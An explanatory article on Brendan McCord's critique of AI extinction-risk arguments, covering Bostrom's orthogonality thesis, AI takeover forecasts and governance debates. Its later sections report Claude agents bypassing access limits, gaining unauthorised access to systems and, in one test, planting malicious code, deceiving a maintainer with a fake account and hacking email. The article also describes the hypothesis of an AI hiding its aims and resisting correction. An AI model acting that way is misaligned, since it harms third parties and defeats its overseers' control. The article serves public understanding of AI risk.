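# Brendan McCord's critique of existential-risk arguments about AI

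## Who is Brendan McCord, and what is he arguing against?

Brendan McCord is an American technology entrepreneur and the founder of the Cosmos Institute, a non-profit in Austin, Texas, that teaches and funds people who want to bring philosophy into building AI. Since about early 2024 he has criticised the movements that warn of human extinction from AI. He thinks they reason too narrowly, invite central control and neglect what makes a human life go well. Opponents often call people with such fears "doomers", and McCord calls their outlook "existential pessimism". He also rejects the opposite outlook, accelerationism, which holds that AI should advance as fast as possible.

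McCord went from MIT into the US Navy's submarine service, where he spent 610 days underwater. Big Think's profile *Brendan McCord* credits him as principal founder of the first applied AI organisation at the US Department of Defense and as author of the department's first AI strategy. He also founded and led two AI start-ups, which he sold for a combined $400 million. He came to philosophy late, around the time he sold the companies and his second child was born. He drew up a reading list and spent three or four hours a night on it.

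The Cosmos Institute officially launched in the first week of September 2024, according to Majic Predin's *Bridging Philosophy And AI* (2024). Its best-known partner is Oxford, home of the Human-Centered AI Lab, which aims to build ideas such as reason, decentralisation and human autonomy into working AI systems, according to the University of Oxford's *Launch of new Human-Centered AI Lab*. The philosopher Philipp Koralus directs the lab and holds a chair named after McCord. The institute also makes small grants, usually between $2,000 and $10,000, and had backed 100 projects in a year by the time of McCord and Green's *From Philosophy to Code* (2025), an Oxford podcast interview. Its founding fellows include the economist Tyler Cowen and Jack Clark, co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, so McCord makes his criticisms from well inside the technology world.

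### The case for existential risk from AI

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that could cause the premature extinction of Earth's intelligent life or permanently and drastically damage its potential. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would count even if everyone survived it, but a war that killed a billion people might not if the survivors could rebuild.

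The usual argument that AI poses such a risk runs in four steps.

1. AI systems may come to exceed human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks, including science, persuasion, planning and the design of further AI. Writers on the subject call such a system a superintelligence.
2. Its goals may not match human ones. Developers train modern systems instead of writing their goals in by hand, and a system that behaves well in training may have learned some other aim than the intended one. More intelligence would not repair the mismatch. Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, and his illustration is a superintelligence that wants only paperclips and uses up everything, people included, to make them.
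3. People may be unable to correct it. Whatever an agent wants, it will usually get more of it by staying switched on, keeping its present goal and gathering resources. A capable enough system would therefore have a reason to resist changes, or to hide its aims until resistance was safe.
4. The loss could be permanent. Societies normally learn from accidents and try again, but people who had lost control to something that outmatched them might never get a second attempt.

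The argument depends on all four steps, but it doesn't require the machine to be malicious or conscious. People who take it seriously still disagree about how probable each step is. RobertM, who replied to McCord when the Cosmos Institute posted its launch announcement on the rationalist forum LessWrong, traced his colleagues' estimates to beliefs about how capable future systems will be relative to humans, and what motives they will have if companies keep building them the current way. Those questions concern steps one and two, and McCord's main essay on the subject barely addresses them.

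### McCord's map of the field

That essay is the Cosmos Institute's *Existential Pessimism vs. Accelerationism*, which appeared around New Year 2024. The news aggregator Techmeme listed it under a link numbered 240104, which fits the site's usual date code for 4 January 2024. The number appears in a repost of the listing, *A look at the current AI philosophy landscape* (2024). The essay may have gone up in the last days of December, since one early reader's comment describes an article from May 2023 as published "earlier this year". McCord later dated the essay to 2024.

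In the essay, McCord sorts schools of thought by how pessimistic or optimistic they are, and by whether they are preoccupied with means or ask what ends technology should serve. He places many existing movements on the side of means. At the pessimistic end he puts rationalism, longtermism and effective altruism, which he considers so entangled that he calls them "three philosophies in a trench coat". He summarizes their shared position as the fear that superintelligence may kill everyone, which covers only the first half of Bostrom's definition. One of McCord's own fears, a future in which human freedom has become irrelevant, could qualify as an existential catastrophe under the second half if the loss were permanent.

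Rationalism here means the online community that formed around the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Scott Alexander, which has little to do with the older philosophical school. McCord describes its idea of reason as "Bayesian updating with a value function over outcomes", meaning that a person revises probabilities as evidence comes in, then picks the action whose likely results score best. He thinks this picture of reason is far too narrow. He says rationalists also put preserving life first, since every other good depends on it, and that this leads them to hope technology will one day free people from suffering and death. His example is Yudkowsky's novel-length fan fiction, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*.

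Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. McCord calls it future-oriented and self-sacrificial, and he asks why longtermists focus on AI when asteroids and viruses also threaten humanity. He answers on their behalf that AI is a technology of prediction and control, and that its power will eventually conflict with that of its supposed masters. He borrows another image from Bostrom, an urn from which humanity keeps drawing balls, one of which may be black and fatal. Bostrom uses the balls to represent new inventions of any kind, but McCord applies the image only to people's dealings with AI.

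Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. McCord reads it as a philosophy that judges acts by their results and gives no extra weight to people who are near in space or time. A unit of welfare counts the same whether it belongs to oneself, a child in Africa, someone seventeen generations from now or, more controversially, a shrimp. On this view, protecting the future becomes an altruist's most important task because it could hold so many more lives than the present. This fairly describes one line of thought within the movement, but it is too strict as a description of its members. RobertM objected that very few effective altruists are thoroughgoing utilitarians about impartiality.

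The word "pessimism" also drew complaints. One reader commented on the Cosmos Institute essay that most of the early AI safety thinkers were "incredible optimists" and that many were technological utopians. McCord partly concedes this in his own account of rationalism, since people who hope to abolish death are not pessimistic about technology. The label better describes their forecast. Someone can expect disaster if AI development continues on its present course and great benefits if it changes course, and Yudkowsky has held roughly that view for years.

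Grouping the three schools also makes worry about AI look like a consequence of longtermist or utilitarian philosophy, although the four-step argument depends on neither. A superintelligence that killed everyone would kill the people alive at the time, so anyone who cares about them has a reason to prevent it. RobertM, who thinks the danger is serious, says he is not a longtermist.

### Accelerationism and the "third way"

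Effective accelerationism (e/acc) was at its most fashionable when McCord wrote. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute had published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause work on systems more powerful than GPT-4. *Tech Strikes Back*, in The New Atlantis, portrays e/acc as a counterweight to such caution and to wider public unease about the technology industry. Followers of e/acc held that people learn what a technology does by building it.

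McCord sympathizes a good deal with accelerationists. He likes their gratitude for what science and capitalism have achieved, and he accepts the argument, which the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen takes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, that markets discover and use knowledge no planner could collect. But he objects that accelerationists have kept the markets of classical liberalism and dropped its moral and political framework. Locke and Montesquieu looked to natural rights, individual freedom and limited constitutional government to guide progress. E/acc and Andreessen's closely related "techno-optimism" almost treat technology and capital together as a system that guides itself. Growth then becomes the goal, and McCord asks what purpose it should serve.

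He also finds two incompatible pictures of AI in the movement. Some accelerationists regard human beings as products of thermodynamic laws, a stage in a process that may go on without them, and can calmly contemplate handing the future to machines. Others, including Andreessen in some passages, see AI as a powerful tool for human purposes. McCord argues that accelerationists must choose between these views. If AI is a tool, people have to decide what to use it for, and they face all the old difficulties of moral argument again. If AI is nature's own optimising process at work, people are only its passive instruments, and it makes no sense to talk of human liberation.

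This is a good argument against anyone who holds both pictures at once. It is much weaker against an accelerationist who thinks AI is a tool and expects markets and existing law to sort out its uses. McCord describes this tool-minded wing as incremental and free of utopian hopes. His complaint about it is milder. He says its enthusiasts tend to dismiss doubts about technology before anyone has examined them.

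McCord's alternative is a "third way", or "balanced, enterprising optimism", though it is closer to the accelerationists' position than the name "third way" suggests. He shares their belief in progress and an open future, but does not treat progress as an end in itself. He wants technologists to study the old questions about the good life before deciding what to build, and he prefers gradual, decentralised reform to redesigning society from above.

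In The New Atlantis' *Ethics Won't Save Us From AI*, the philosopher R. J. Snell argued that McCord's position is too thin. He criticized McCord's remark that reason should act as an umpire among competing views. An umpire has to know the purpose of the game, Snell argued, and McCord offers no settled account of what human beings are for. Snell recommended the Aristotelian tradition, which has one. His criticism is fair to McCord's essay but less fair to what followed, since the Cosmos Institute's launch announcement drew on Aristotle for its idea of autonomy and listed self-mastery and courage among the traits worth protecting. McCord still expects free people to work out for themselves how to rank life's ends, though, and Snell doubted that reason can do that without a tradition to supply the ranking.

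McCord writes that the institute sympathises with "the existential risk school in the concern for catastrophe" and encourages constructive work on all perceived risks, including catastrophes for the whole species. His essay gives no estimate of the probability of extinction, and it never calls the danger imaginary. But he refuses to make extinction the only concern, partly because he doubts how well anyone can imagine possible futures or steer technology over the long term, and partly because he fears people may lose other things, such as freedom, excellence, meaning and dignity.

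### From the essay to 2026

McCord made the argument on podcasts within a few months. The notes for Infinite Loops' *AI and the Philosophy of Technology*, released on 28 March 2024, list segments on existential risk and on "The Religious Nature of the E/Acc Movement". In the launch announcement that autumn, he wrote that he understood "the appeal of saving humanity from extinction", but called a pause in AI development impossible in an open society and unwise.

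By December 2024, McCord had expanded the essay's two main tendencies to four approaches to AI, which he discussed with Lonsdale (2024) in *What Can Aristotle Teach Us About AI?* The four are "doomsayers", accelerationists, regulators and techno-authoritarians, according to Lonsdale's show notes, and McCord explained where each falls short. The two additions both concern who governs AI, which suggests that he was paying more attention to political power.

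In 2025 McCord turned to what AI does to the people who use it. His essay "Live by the Claude, Die by the Claude", which the Cosmos Institute published on 9 August, took its title from a joke about teenagers who let Anthropic's chatbot run their lives. *Transcript for Interview with Brendan McCord on Autonomy and AI* (Bi, 2025) followed a month later. Johnathan Bi, who runs Cosmos with McCord, opened with a section headed "Against the Pessimists" and introduced McCord as someone who thinks the real danger lies in handing decisions over to AI. Bi's own summary, *The One Thing You Must Never Outsource*, begins with the claim that the real risk of AI "isn't extinction", which goes further than McCord does in his own writing.

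In an Oxford interview in October 2025, the host, Caroline Green, suggested that talk of an existential threat was fading. Without agreeing or disagreeing, McCord pointed out that some 70 people, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, had called for "red lines" that week, and that the United States had said the same week that it would not accept global governance on the issue. He said he had founded Cosmos partly because both camps held "very reductionist positions on what it means to be human". He granted that high stakes call for careful thought, but complained that human flourishing gets far too little work and money by comparison.

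In 2026 McCord kept the same position but said much less about the rival schools. In a written Q&A hosted by the Cosmos Institute, he scarcely mentioned rationalists or longtermists. He brought up accelerationists mainly to say that they miss what religious conservatives and social democrats both see, that communities form people and that work is bound up with dignity. In May he joined Jack Clark for a public conversation at Oxford. It followed a lecture in which Clark dwelt on mental autonomy and human sovereignty, according to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *2026 Cosmos HAI Lab Lecture with Jack Clark, Co-founder of Anthropic* (2026). The Cosmos Institute's current description of itself, *AI is remaking the institutions of a free society*, refers to helping people "author our own lives" and does not mention extinction.

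A participant in the session asked McCord whether a superintelligence would be safe, and he answered that nobody should take that for granted. He would trust very capable systems only as far as people could still correct them, contest their advice and refuse it, and only inside institutions that keep people using their own judgment. Most writers on existential risk would accept the first condition, since it restates the third step of their own argument as a requirement. But McCord said he worries most about the gradual erosion of people's capacity for inquiry, judgment and self-government, which even a perfectly obedient AI could cause.

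## What does he say is wrong with the argument for extinction risk?

McCord makes four objections in his essay. He says that rationalists reduce reason to a kind of calculation, that effective altruists treat an infinite loss as decisive however small its probability, that they measure different kinds of goods on a single scale, and that nobody can foresee what a technology will do in the long run. He adds that fear and hope both distort judgement. He mostly criticizes how his opponents think and says very little about whether AI could escape human control.

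### Reason as calculation

Suppose an engineer puts the chance that an AI model hides its aims at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. She then sees it do something that is three times as likely from a model that hides its aims as from one that doesn't. Under Bayesian updating, she multiplies her odds by three, which gives 3 to 9, or a 25% chance. She then uses the new figure to compare her options.

In his Cosmos Institute essay, McCord calls this "a very myopic notion of rationality" and says it would have been alien to Plato, Aristotle and Kant. He has a point, since the rule doesn't tell the engineer what to value, and McCord thinks reason should help people choose their ends as well as their means. But someone who reasons about ends can still want a good forecast of whether an AI system will obey its developers, and Aristotle's account of the good life won't help anyone make one.

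McCord's broader idea of reason even helps the case he is criticising, which needs a machine that is very good at achieving its goals but has no good ones. Anyone who thinks wisdom is more than calculation should find such a machine easy to imagine. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, deliberately leaves room for this view. He uses "intelligence" to mean only skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, and separates it from rationality in any richer sense. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his pain on any day except a future Tuesday. Parfit thought this man irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be a brilliant planner. Bostrom even allows that there may be objective moral facts that would move any fully rational agent, since a superintelligence might lack the faculty needed to grasp them.

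McCord sums up Bostrom's orthogonality thesis as the claim that intelligence has no bearing on "morality, control, or alignment". This is wrong about control. Bostrom thinks a more intelligent agent is more likely to notice that surviving and keeping its goals unchanged would serve its purposes, which makes it harder to control. The thesis itself is only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not how likely developers are to build a dangerous agent.

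Ben Garfinkel, then a research fellow at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, criticised that gap in an interview with Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020), *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*. He accepted the thesis but doubted that developers would build a very capable system first and look for the right goals afterwards. His example was a cleaning robot that its makers reward only for removing dust. It would rip open cushions and throw out dusty valuables, and the makers would notice long before it became superintelligent. They would have to get its goals roughly right before it was useful. Garfinkel admitted that his argument is weaker for an AI that plans cities, which might look competent while its goals were slightly wrong, because people find bad city plans harder to spot than torn cushions. McCord's essay contains nothing like Garfinkel's argument, which weakens the classic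 case more than a complaint about narrow reason does.

### Tiny probabilities and infinite losses

McCord's objection to effective altruism is more mathematical. He writes that when the movement turns to AI, it ends up with a "problematic equation" in which even a tiny probability of doom, multiplied by negative infinity "utils" (units of welfare), comes to negative infinity. This is an expected value calculation, which multiplies how good or bad an outcome is by its probability. The table compares the results when extinction counts as infinitely bad and when it counts as the deaths of the roughly 8 billion people now alive.

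| Probability that everyone dies | Expected loss, if extinction is infinitely bad | Expected deaths, if extinction means 8 billion deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | infinite | 80 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | infinite | 8 million |
| 1 in a billion | infinite | 8 |

McCord is right to reject treating extinction as an infinite loss, because the results in the middle column are absurd. On those numbers, cutting the risk from one in a thousand to one in a billion achieves nothing. Almost any action has some remote chance of contributing to extinction, so getting out of bed would be as bad as starting a nuclear war. An infinite loss can't even support caution, because it makes every option look equally bad.

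The case for caution doesn't depend on it, though. Counting only people alive today, a 1% risk means 80 million expected deaths, about as many as died in the Second World War. Lowering the risk from 1% to 0.9% would save 8 million lives in expectation. Slowing AI down might also delay new medicines, so these figures don't settle what anyone should do, but governments regularly weigh finite risks against costs.

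Most people who work on AI risk don't think the probability is tiny. The philosopher William MacAskill, whom McCord calls effective altruism's "chief theorist", told Mounk in *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism* that he puts the risk of losing control to AI, with mass violence or mass harm to people, between 1% and 10%. He placed himself at the optimistic end and said that many others put the risk at about one in three over the coming decades. Toby Ord, also a philosopher in the movement, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within a century at one in ten in his book *The Precipice* (2020). MacAskill also gave a reason to work on such risks that doesn't depend on the distant future. He thinks the benefit to people alive today may rival that of malaria nets, though the evidence is shakier.

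The argument can still depend on tiny probabilities. Philosophers call this problem "Pascal's mugging", after a story in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an enormous reward later. However little you believe him, he can always promise enough to make up for your doubt. Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, points out that the relevant probability is the chance of making a difference. A 10% risk gives nobody a reason to act if nobody can reduce it. Thornley thinks the chance of making a difference is far from negligible, because a small number of executives and officials make the important decisions and other people can reach them. Even a small chance may be enough. If one person's career lowered the risk of extinction by one in a hundred million, it would save 80 lives in expectation. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*,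 a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that people routinely insure against or prevent one-in-a-million risks, and nobody calls this Pascal's mugging.

McCord's objection works better against longtermists whose argument depends on the size of the future, because a large enough finite number of lives causes nearly the same problem as an infinite one. One estimate puts the number of possible future lives at 10^52. On that estimate, lowering the risk of extinction by one part in 10^30 is worth 10^22 lives, far more than the number of people who have ever lived.

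A reader who commented on the Cosmos Institute essay accused McCord of "maliciously" misrepresenting the whole subject. The reader couldn't recall any writer who made the claim McCord describes, and said he had failed an "ideological Turing test", meaning that he couldn't state his opponents' view in a way they would accept as their own. The reader is right that the equation misdescribes the usual case for AI safety. McCord quotes nobody who uses it, and he could have seen from published risk estimates that most people in the field don't rely on it.

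But the reader goes too far. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* itself warns against "reckless appeals to astronomical stakes", which suggests that some people make them. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, another forum post, rejects the idea that a one-in-a-sextillion chance of improving the future would be the most important thing a person could work on. It also criticises people who use that idea to dismiss all work on existential risk, and McCord comes close to doing so. The reader also complained that the essay equates effective altruism with accelerationism, but McCord puts them at opposite ends of his map. McCord doesn't appear to have replied in public.

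### One currency for every good

McCord also thinks effective altruists treat very different goods as interchangeable. His examples are love within a family, courageous self-sacrifice in war and religious devotion. Most people wouldn't trade one of these for a fixed amount of another. He asks why the amount of suffering should matter more than the kind, if reason tells us to ignore how near a sufferer is. He also asks how anyone could rank the kinds.

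Another commenter on the Cosmos Institute essay answered that more suffering is obviously worse. The commenter granted that different kinds of suffering are hard to compare, but argued that everyone has to compare them because resources are limited, and that effective altruists at least try to do it systematically. This seems right, since a hospital with one free bed has to choose between patients with different needs even if it has no theory of how to compare them.

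MacAskill's own position is also less strictly utilitarian than the one McCord gives him. He told Mounk that people confuse effective altruism with utilitarianism, which is more controversial. He asks his listeners to imagine one child from their own community drowning in one pond and a hundred children drowning in another. MacAskill accepts that the community tie may give them some extra reason to help the one child, but not enough to outweigh a hundred lives. A person can agree with this without believing that a unit of well-being counts the same no matter who receives it.

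Extinction is also an unusually bad example for McCord's purpose, because it would end love, courage and devotion alike, and we can see that without weighing them against one another. Comparing values becomes difficult again when we decide how to prevent extinction. If a law would cut the risk by one percentage point but also restrict research or private computing, somebody has to decide how much freedom that reduction is worth, and McCord is right that adding up utils won't settle it.

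### Foresight, fear and hope

Finally, McCord doubts human foresight, so he prefers efforts that "preserve our ability to learn as we go". This is his best objection and the only one that bears directly on forecasts about AI.

McCord's argument that the future is unknowable applies to optimistic forecasts too. If nobody can foresee what a technology will do, nobody can be confident that it will be safe. MacAskill made this point in his conversation with Mounk. People have repeatedly said that AI would never manage some task, and it then did. Forecasters and machine-learning researchers who were surveyed also expected much slower progress than happened. MacAskill concluded that ruling out several more years of rapid progress requires great confidence. McCord also makes a long-range forecast of his own, that personalised AI could become a seemingly neutral arbiter and weaken people's ability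 to form independent judgements. That may be a good prediction, but he can't rely on it while dismissing other people's predictions on the grounds that the future is unknowable.

McCord prefers trial and error, which also requires surviving the mistakes. Garfinkel told Lempel and colleagues that if AI improves gradually, people should see mild versions of a safety problem before catastrophic ones and will have time to respond. This gives McCord some support, but it makes the safety of trial and error depend on how gradual progress is, which his essay doesn't discuss.

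McCord says that hope, like fear, "can badly distort reason", and that the dry formality of rationalism has encouraged extremes of both. He also says that the prospect of doom is flattering to the people who work on it, because it makes them "the saviors of humanity". This is probably partly true, but a frightened person can be right, and McCord doesn't show that fear produced anyone's estimate. It would be more useful to ask whether people change their minds when the evidence changes. Garfinkel at first found the classic arguments convincing and later doubted them. Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped invent the technique of training AI on human feedback, has moved the other way. He long believed that AI would take off fairly gradually and that people could make it safe, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026).

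### What has changed since the essay

In November 2026 Christiano gave a series of lectures in Toronto. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that he began with what he called his most important sentence, that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. By a takeover he means that AI systems pursuing goals run the world as humans do now, and that even a president could no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military. A takeover need not mean extinction, but Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die.

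Paul Christiano estimated the risk on a podcast a week later. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, records him saying that the risk over the next year looks "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher if developers race ahead without precautions. He also sees about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, paraphrases him as putting the chance of disaster at 50% if the industry goes as fast as it can. Christiano had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation but stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. One reason he gave for his change of view was that AI systems had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month. Semafor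 reported that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had said in September that a 10% risk of human extinction "seems a not unreasonable estimate".

These are informed guesses that nobody can check against a record of past takeovers, and McCord's warning about foresight applies to them. Still, they are much higher than the tiny probabilities in his equation.

There is also more evidence of AI systems doing things their developers didn't intend. In October 2026 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, a report on its Claude models. Claude had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic said the known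 cases had minimal real-world effects. It then cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern (2026) in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four occasions when Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The evaluators had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had left it connected, so confusion may explain part of what it did. Anthropic considered these cases much less serious than some it had reported earlier.

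In Toronto, Christiano described a case that is harder to excuse. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that the agent hid what it had done from the person who maintained the code, created a fake user to argue for accepting it, and hacked the maintainer's email.

These incidents support parts of the argument for existential risk, because they show that a system useful enough to deploy can treat a rule or a person as an obstacle to finishing a task. This is close to the weak spot Garfinkel admitted, since the developers had got Claude's goals right enough to use it but not to trust it. The incidents don't show that Claude has a lasting aim of its own or that people have lost the power to correct it. Anthropic found the problems and changed its procedures, much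 as McCord's approach of learning as we go would recommend. Christiano worries that there may soon be too little time to keep doing this.

McCord's objections to Bayesian reason, infinite losses and moral arithmetic don't address any of this. They would be equally strong or weak if every AI system ever built had behaved perfectly. To show that the danger is small, a critic has to argue about the AI systems themselves. The philosopher David Thorstad does so in *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, an interview with Haimes recorded in October 2025. He disputes the hypothesis that AI systems' intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate until it far exceeds ours, and he objects that arguments like it have drawn money away from charities that can save a life for about $5,000. Christiano's forecast for the next year relies on a rapid acceleration of this sort, so if Thorstad is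 right, the forecast is probably much too high. The AI results of 2026 make Thorstad's position harder to defend than when he gave the interview, but he does address the premise that matters most.

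## Does fear of catastrophe lead to centralised control of AI?

McCord thinks it easily can. In his Cosmos Institute essay, he warns against "a world-state or other authoritarian means of directing technology", even when the aim is to reduce risk. He doesn't spell out how fear of extinction would lead to such control, but his scattered remarks suggest a three-step argument.

1. If a single mistake with AI could end humanity, people can't afford to make it and learn from it. Trial and error then looks unacceptable.
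2. Many companies and governments could make that mistake. To be sure of preventing it, some authority would have to watch all of them and have the power to stop any of them.
3. An authority that strong threatens freedom. It also threatens learning, because nobody else may try a different approach and show that the authority was wrong.

McCord has defended trial and error in other settings too. In the Oxford interview, he and Green discussed how people learn from bad decisions, and McCord said that protecting people from every bad decision would take "an unacceptable level of paternalism". But he was talking about individual lives, not about mistakes that nobody would survive. The third step is also hard to dispute. The argument is weakest at the second step, because the amount of control needed to prevent a catastrophe depends on how many people could cause one and how easily others could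 notice them preparing it.

### Designed order and evolved order

McCord explains his preference with two Greek words for order. *Taxis* is order that somebody designs and imposes from above, as a general arranges an army. *Kosmos* is order that grows out of many people's separate choices, as the grammar of a language does. McCord distrusts *taxis*, so he wants reform to be gradual and decentralised.

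Friedrich Hayek made this contrast central to his political theory in *Law, Legislation and Liberty* (1973). McCord told Green that Hayek is underappreciated and that technologists should read him on how a society uses knowledge. Hayek's main argument on that subject, in his 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, is that the knowledge an economy runs on never exists in one place. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less of it without knowing why the price rose. A planner would have to ask each of them how much tin they need and what they could use instead, and many of the answers would be out of date by the time they arrived.

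Similarly, doctors, teachers and programmers find out what AI systems are good for, and how they fail, by using them. A single licensing office would learn only a fraction of this. If it banned a useful approach early on, people might never discover the mistake. So Hayek gives McCord a good argument against letting one body decide what AI is for.

The argument is much weaker against a ban on a few very dangerous things. Tin prices work because people who use tin have to pay for it. A company that takes a small chance of killing everyone doesn't pay for the risk it imposes on other people, so prices don't deter it. Hayek also thought that an evolved order needs general rules that bind everybody, such as the laws of property and contract. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), he even argued for an international authority that could stop nations from harming their neighbours, provided its powers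 were mainly to forbid. A rule against releasing AI systems that copy themselves without permission is closer to what Hayek wanted than to the planning he opposed, because it forbids one thing without dictating what anyone should build.

### Did Bostrom recommend a world government?

McCord writes that AI might enable "a centralized, consolidated, and transnational sovereign", and that Bostrom "predicts and indeed recommends" this. McCord cites no text in support. "Predicts" is roughly fair, because in *What Is a Singleton?* (2006) Bostrom hypothesized that intelligent life from Earth will eventually come under a single decision-maker at the highest level. That decision-maker could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a very powerful AI.

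The best evidence for "recommends" comes from Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the source of the urn that McCord borrows. Each ball in the urn is a possible invention, and people can't put a ball back once they have drawn it. Humanity has so far drawn mostly white balls, which are beneficial, and some grey ones, which do moderate harm or mix harm with benefit. A black ball would by default destroy the civilisation that invented it, and Bostrom attributes the fact that nobody has drawn one to luck rather than wise policy. He hypothesises that the urn contains at least one black ball. If so, continued progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes how it governs itself. He sets the threshold for devastation well below extinction, at the death of 15% of the world's population or a fall of more than half in global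 GDP that lasts over a decade.

Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes", a hypothetical in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass murder whatever the punishment. In a world of 8 billion, that is more than 8,000 people who could each destroy a city. Another kind of black ball would be a weapon that gave a decisive advantage to whoever struck first. States might attack with it even though all of them would be better off if none did.

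Bostrom considers two general remedies. The first is policing good enough to intercept anyone who prepares an act of mass destruction, and the second is global governance strong enough to make states cooperate when their security is at stake. He illustrates the first with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone would wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. AI would analyse the recordings in real time, and officers could send the police or a drone to anyone who looked suspicious. Bostrom calculates that this would cost about $140 per person a year, or less than 1% of world GDP in total.

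Bostrom doesn't recommend this, though it's easy to see why it alarms McCord. He says his argument gives a *pro tanto* reason for more surveillance and global governance, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh. He writes that he "offers no judgment about the overall balance of these arguments". He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it's false. He also comes very close to McCord's own objection when he says that surveillance could help despots put down rebellions, and that a bad ideology could capture a world government and prevent anyone from trying an alternative.

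McCord's reading has some basis, though. Bostrom lists worldwide real-time surveillance under "Policy Implications", as something civilisation would need for general protection against certain inventions. He argues that governments may have to build the system before the danger appears, since setting it up would take years and the warning might come only days ahead. He says that some added risk of totalitarianism "might be worth accepting". For the purposes of the hypothesis, he would even accept one superpower strong enough to impose a solution on everyone else. A reader could reasonably conclude that he leans towards these measures.

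Some people reply that cheap vaccines or better protective equipment could defeat an engineered virus without mass surveillance. If these could stop the virus in time, it wouldn't be a black ball by Bostrom's definition. The important question is whether any real technology fits that definition. Bostrom names AI as one possible source of a weapon that rewards striking first, but he doesn't argue that it will be one. He also suggests starting with narrower measures that don't require a world government, such as background checks for staff in some biology laboratories and closer tracking of dangerous materials.

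### How governments use fear

Some researchers who study existential risk share McCord's worry. Zoe Cremer, who worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, and Luke Kemp, who worked at a similar centre in Cambridge, set out an academic version of it in *Democratising Risk* (2021). They are less concerned about researchers' intentions than about what governments might do with researchers' warnings. They describe a "Stomp Reflex", in which governments respond to a threat by taking emergency powers that they later keep. The United States adopted the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and its provisions came to support a large surveillance network. Fear of sudden nuclear war led the country to let the president alone order a nuclear attack.

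Cremer and Kemp also cite a study of natural disasters in which death tolls were higher where governments had used more emergency provisions, even after the researchers adjusted for the severity and size of the disaster. This is only a correlation, and governments may use more powers when a disaster is going badly in ways that the adjustment misses. The nuclear example is stronger evidence, and Bostrom's account of the atomic bomb supports it. When Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons, the government set out to build them as fast as it could. Many of the scientists involved later favoured international control, but by then they had little influence. People who warn that superintelligence would be enormously powerful run a similar risk, since a government may decide that it needs to build it first.

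Cremer and Kemp call surveillance and preventive policing Bostrom's "preferred solution", which overstates his position much as McCord does. Their better point is that armies, large technology firms and powerful states would control the surveillance. These groups often create the most dangerous technologies themselves, and watching everyone else wouldn't stop them from doing so.

McCord and these two critics disagree about what to do instead. Cremer and Kemp ask why existential-risk researchers so rarely consider stopping a dangerous technology. They cite a 1976 convention against military weather modification, which seems to have curtailed research on the subject, and they want the public to deliberate and vote on which technological risks to take. McCord has a harder problem because he called a pause in AI development impossible and unwise. If the development of a dangerous technology can't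 be stopped, governments are left trying to control everyone who might use it, which in some cases would require more surveillance than a ban.

### What the actual proposals would require

Few people who want limits on AI are asking for a panopticon. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, urges governments to agree on a short list of prohibitions by the end of 2026. More than 200 prominent people had signed at the launch, not the 70 that McCord mentioned to Green, and the organisers now count more than 300. The organisers don't insist on any particular prohibition, but their examples include AI control of nuclear weapons, AI systems that replicate themselves without human permission, and the use of AI for mass surveillance.

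The organisers envisage a treaty that each country would write into its own law. National regulators would license advanced AI systems, audit them and punish violations, and an international body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency would check compliance. This would centralise power, which a regulator could misuse to protect favoured companies. But the regulators would mostly watch AI developers, and each government would keep its own army, courts and laws.

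Two days after the launch, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI" at the UN Security Council, according to NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*. He is the official McCord mentioned to Green. The UN's meeting summary, *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*, reports that the American speech called "so-called 'existential risks'" an ideological fixation. The speech also warned that broad overregulation encourages centralisation and makes it more likely that someone will use AI for "tyranny and conquest". In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) said that AI governance "must be local".

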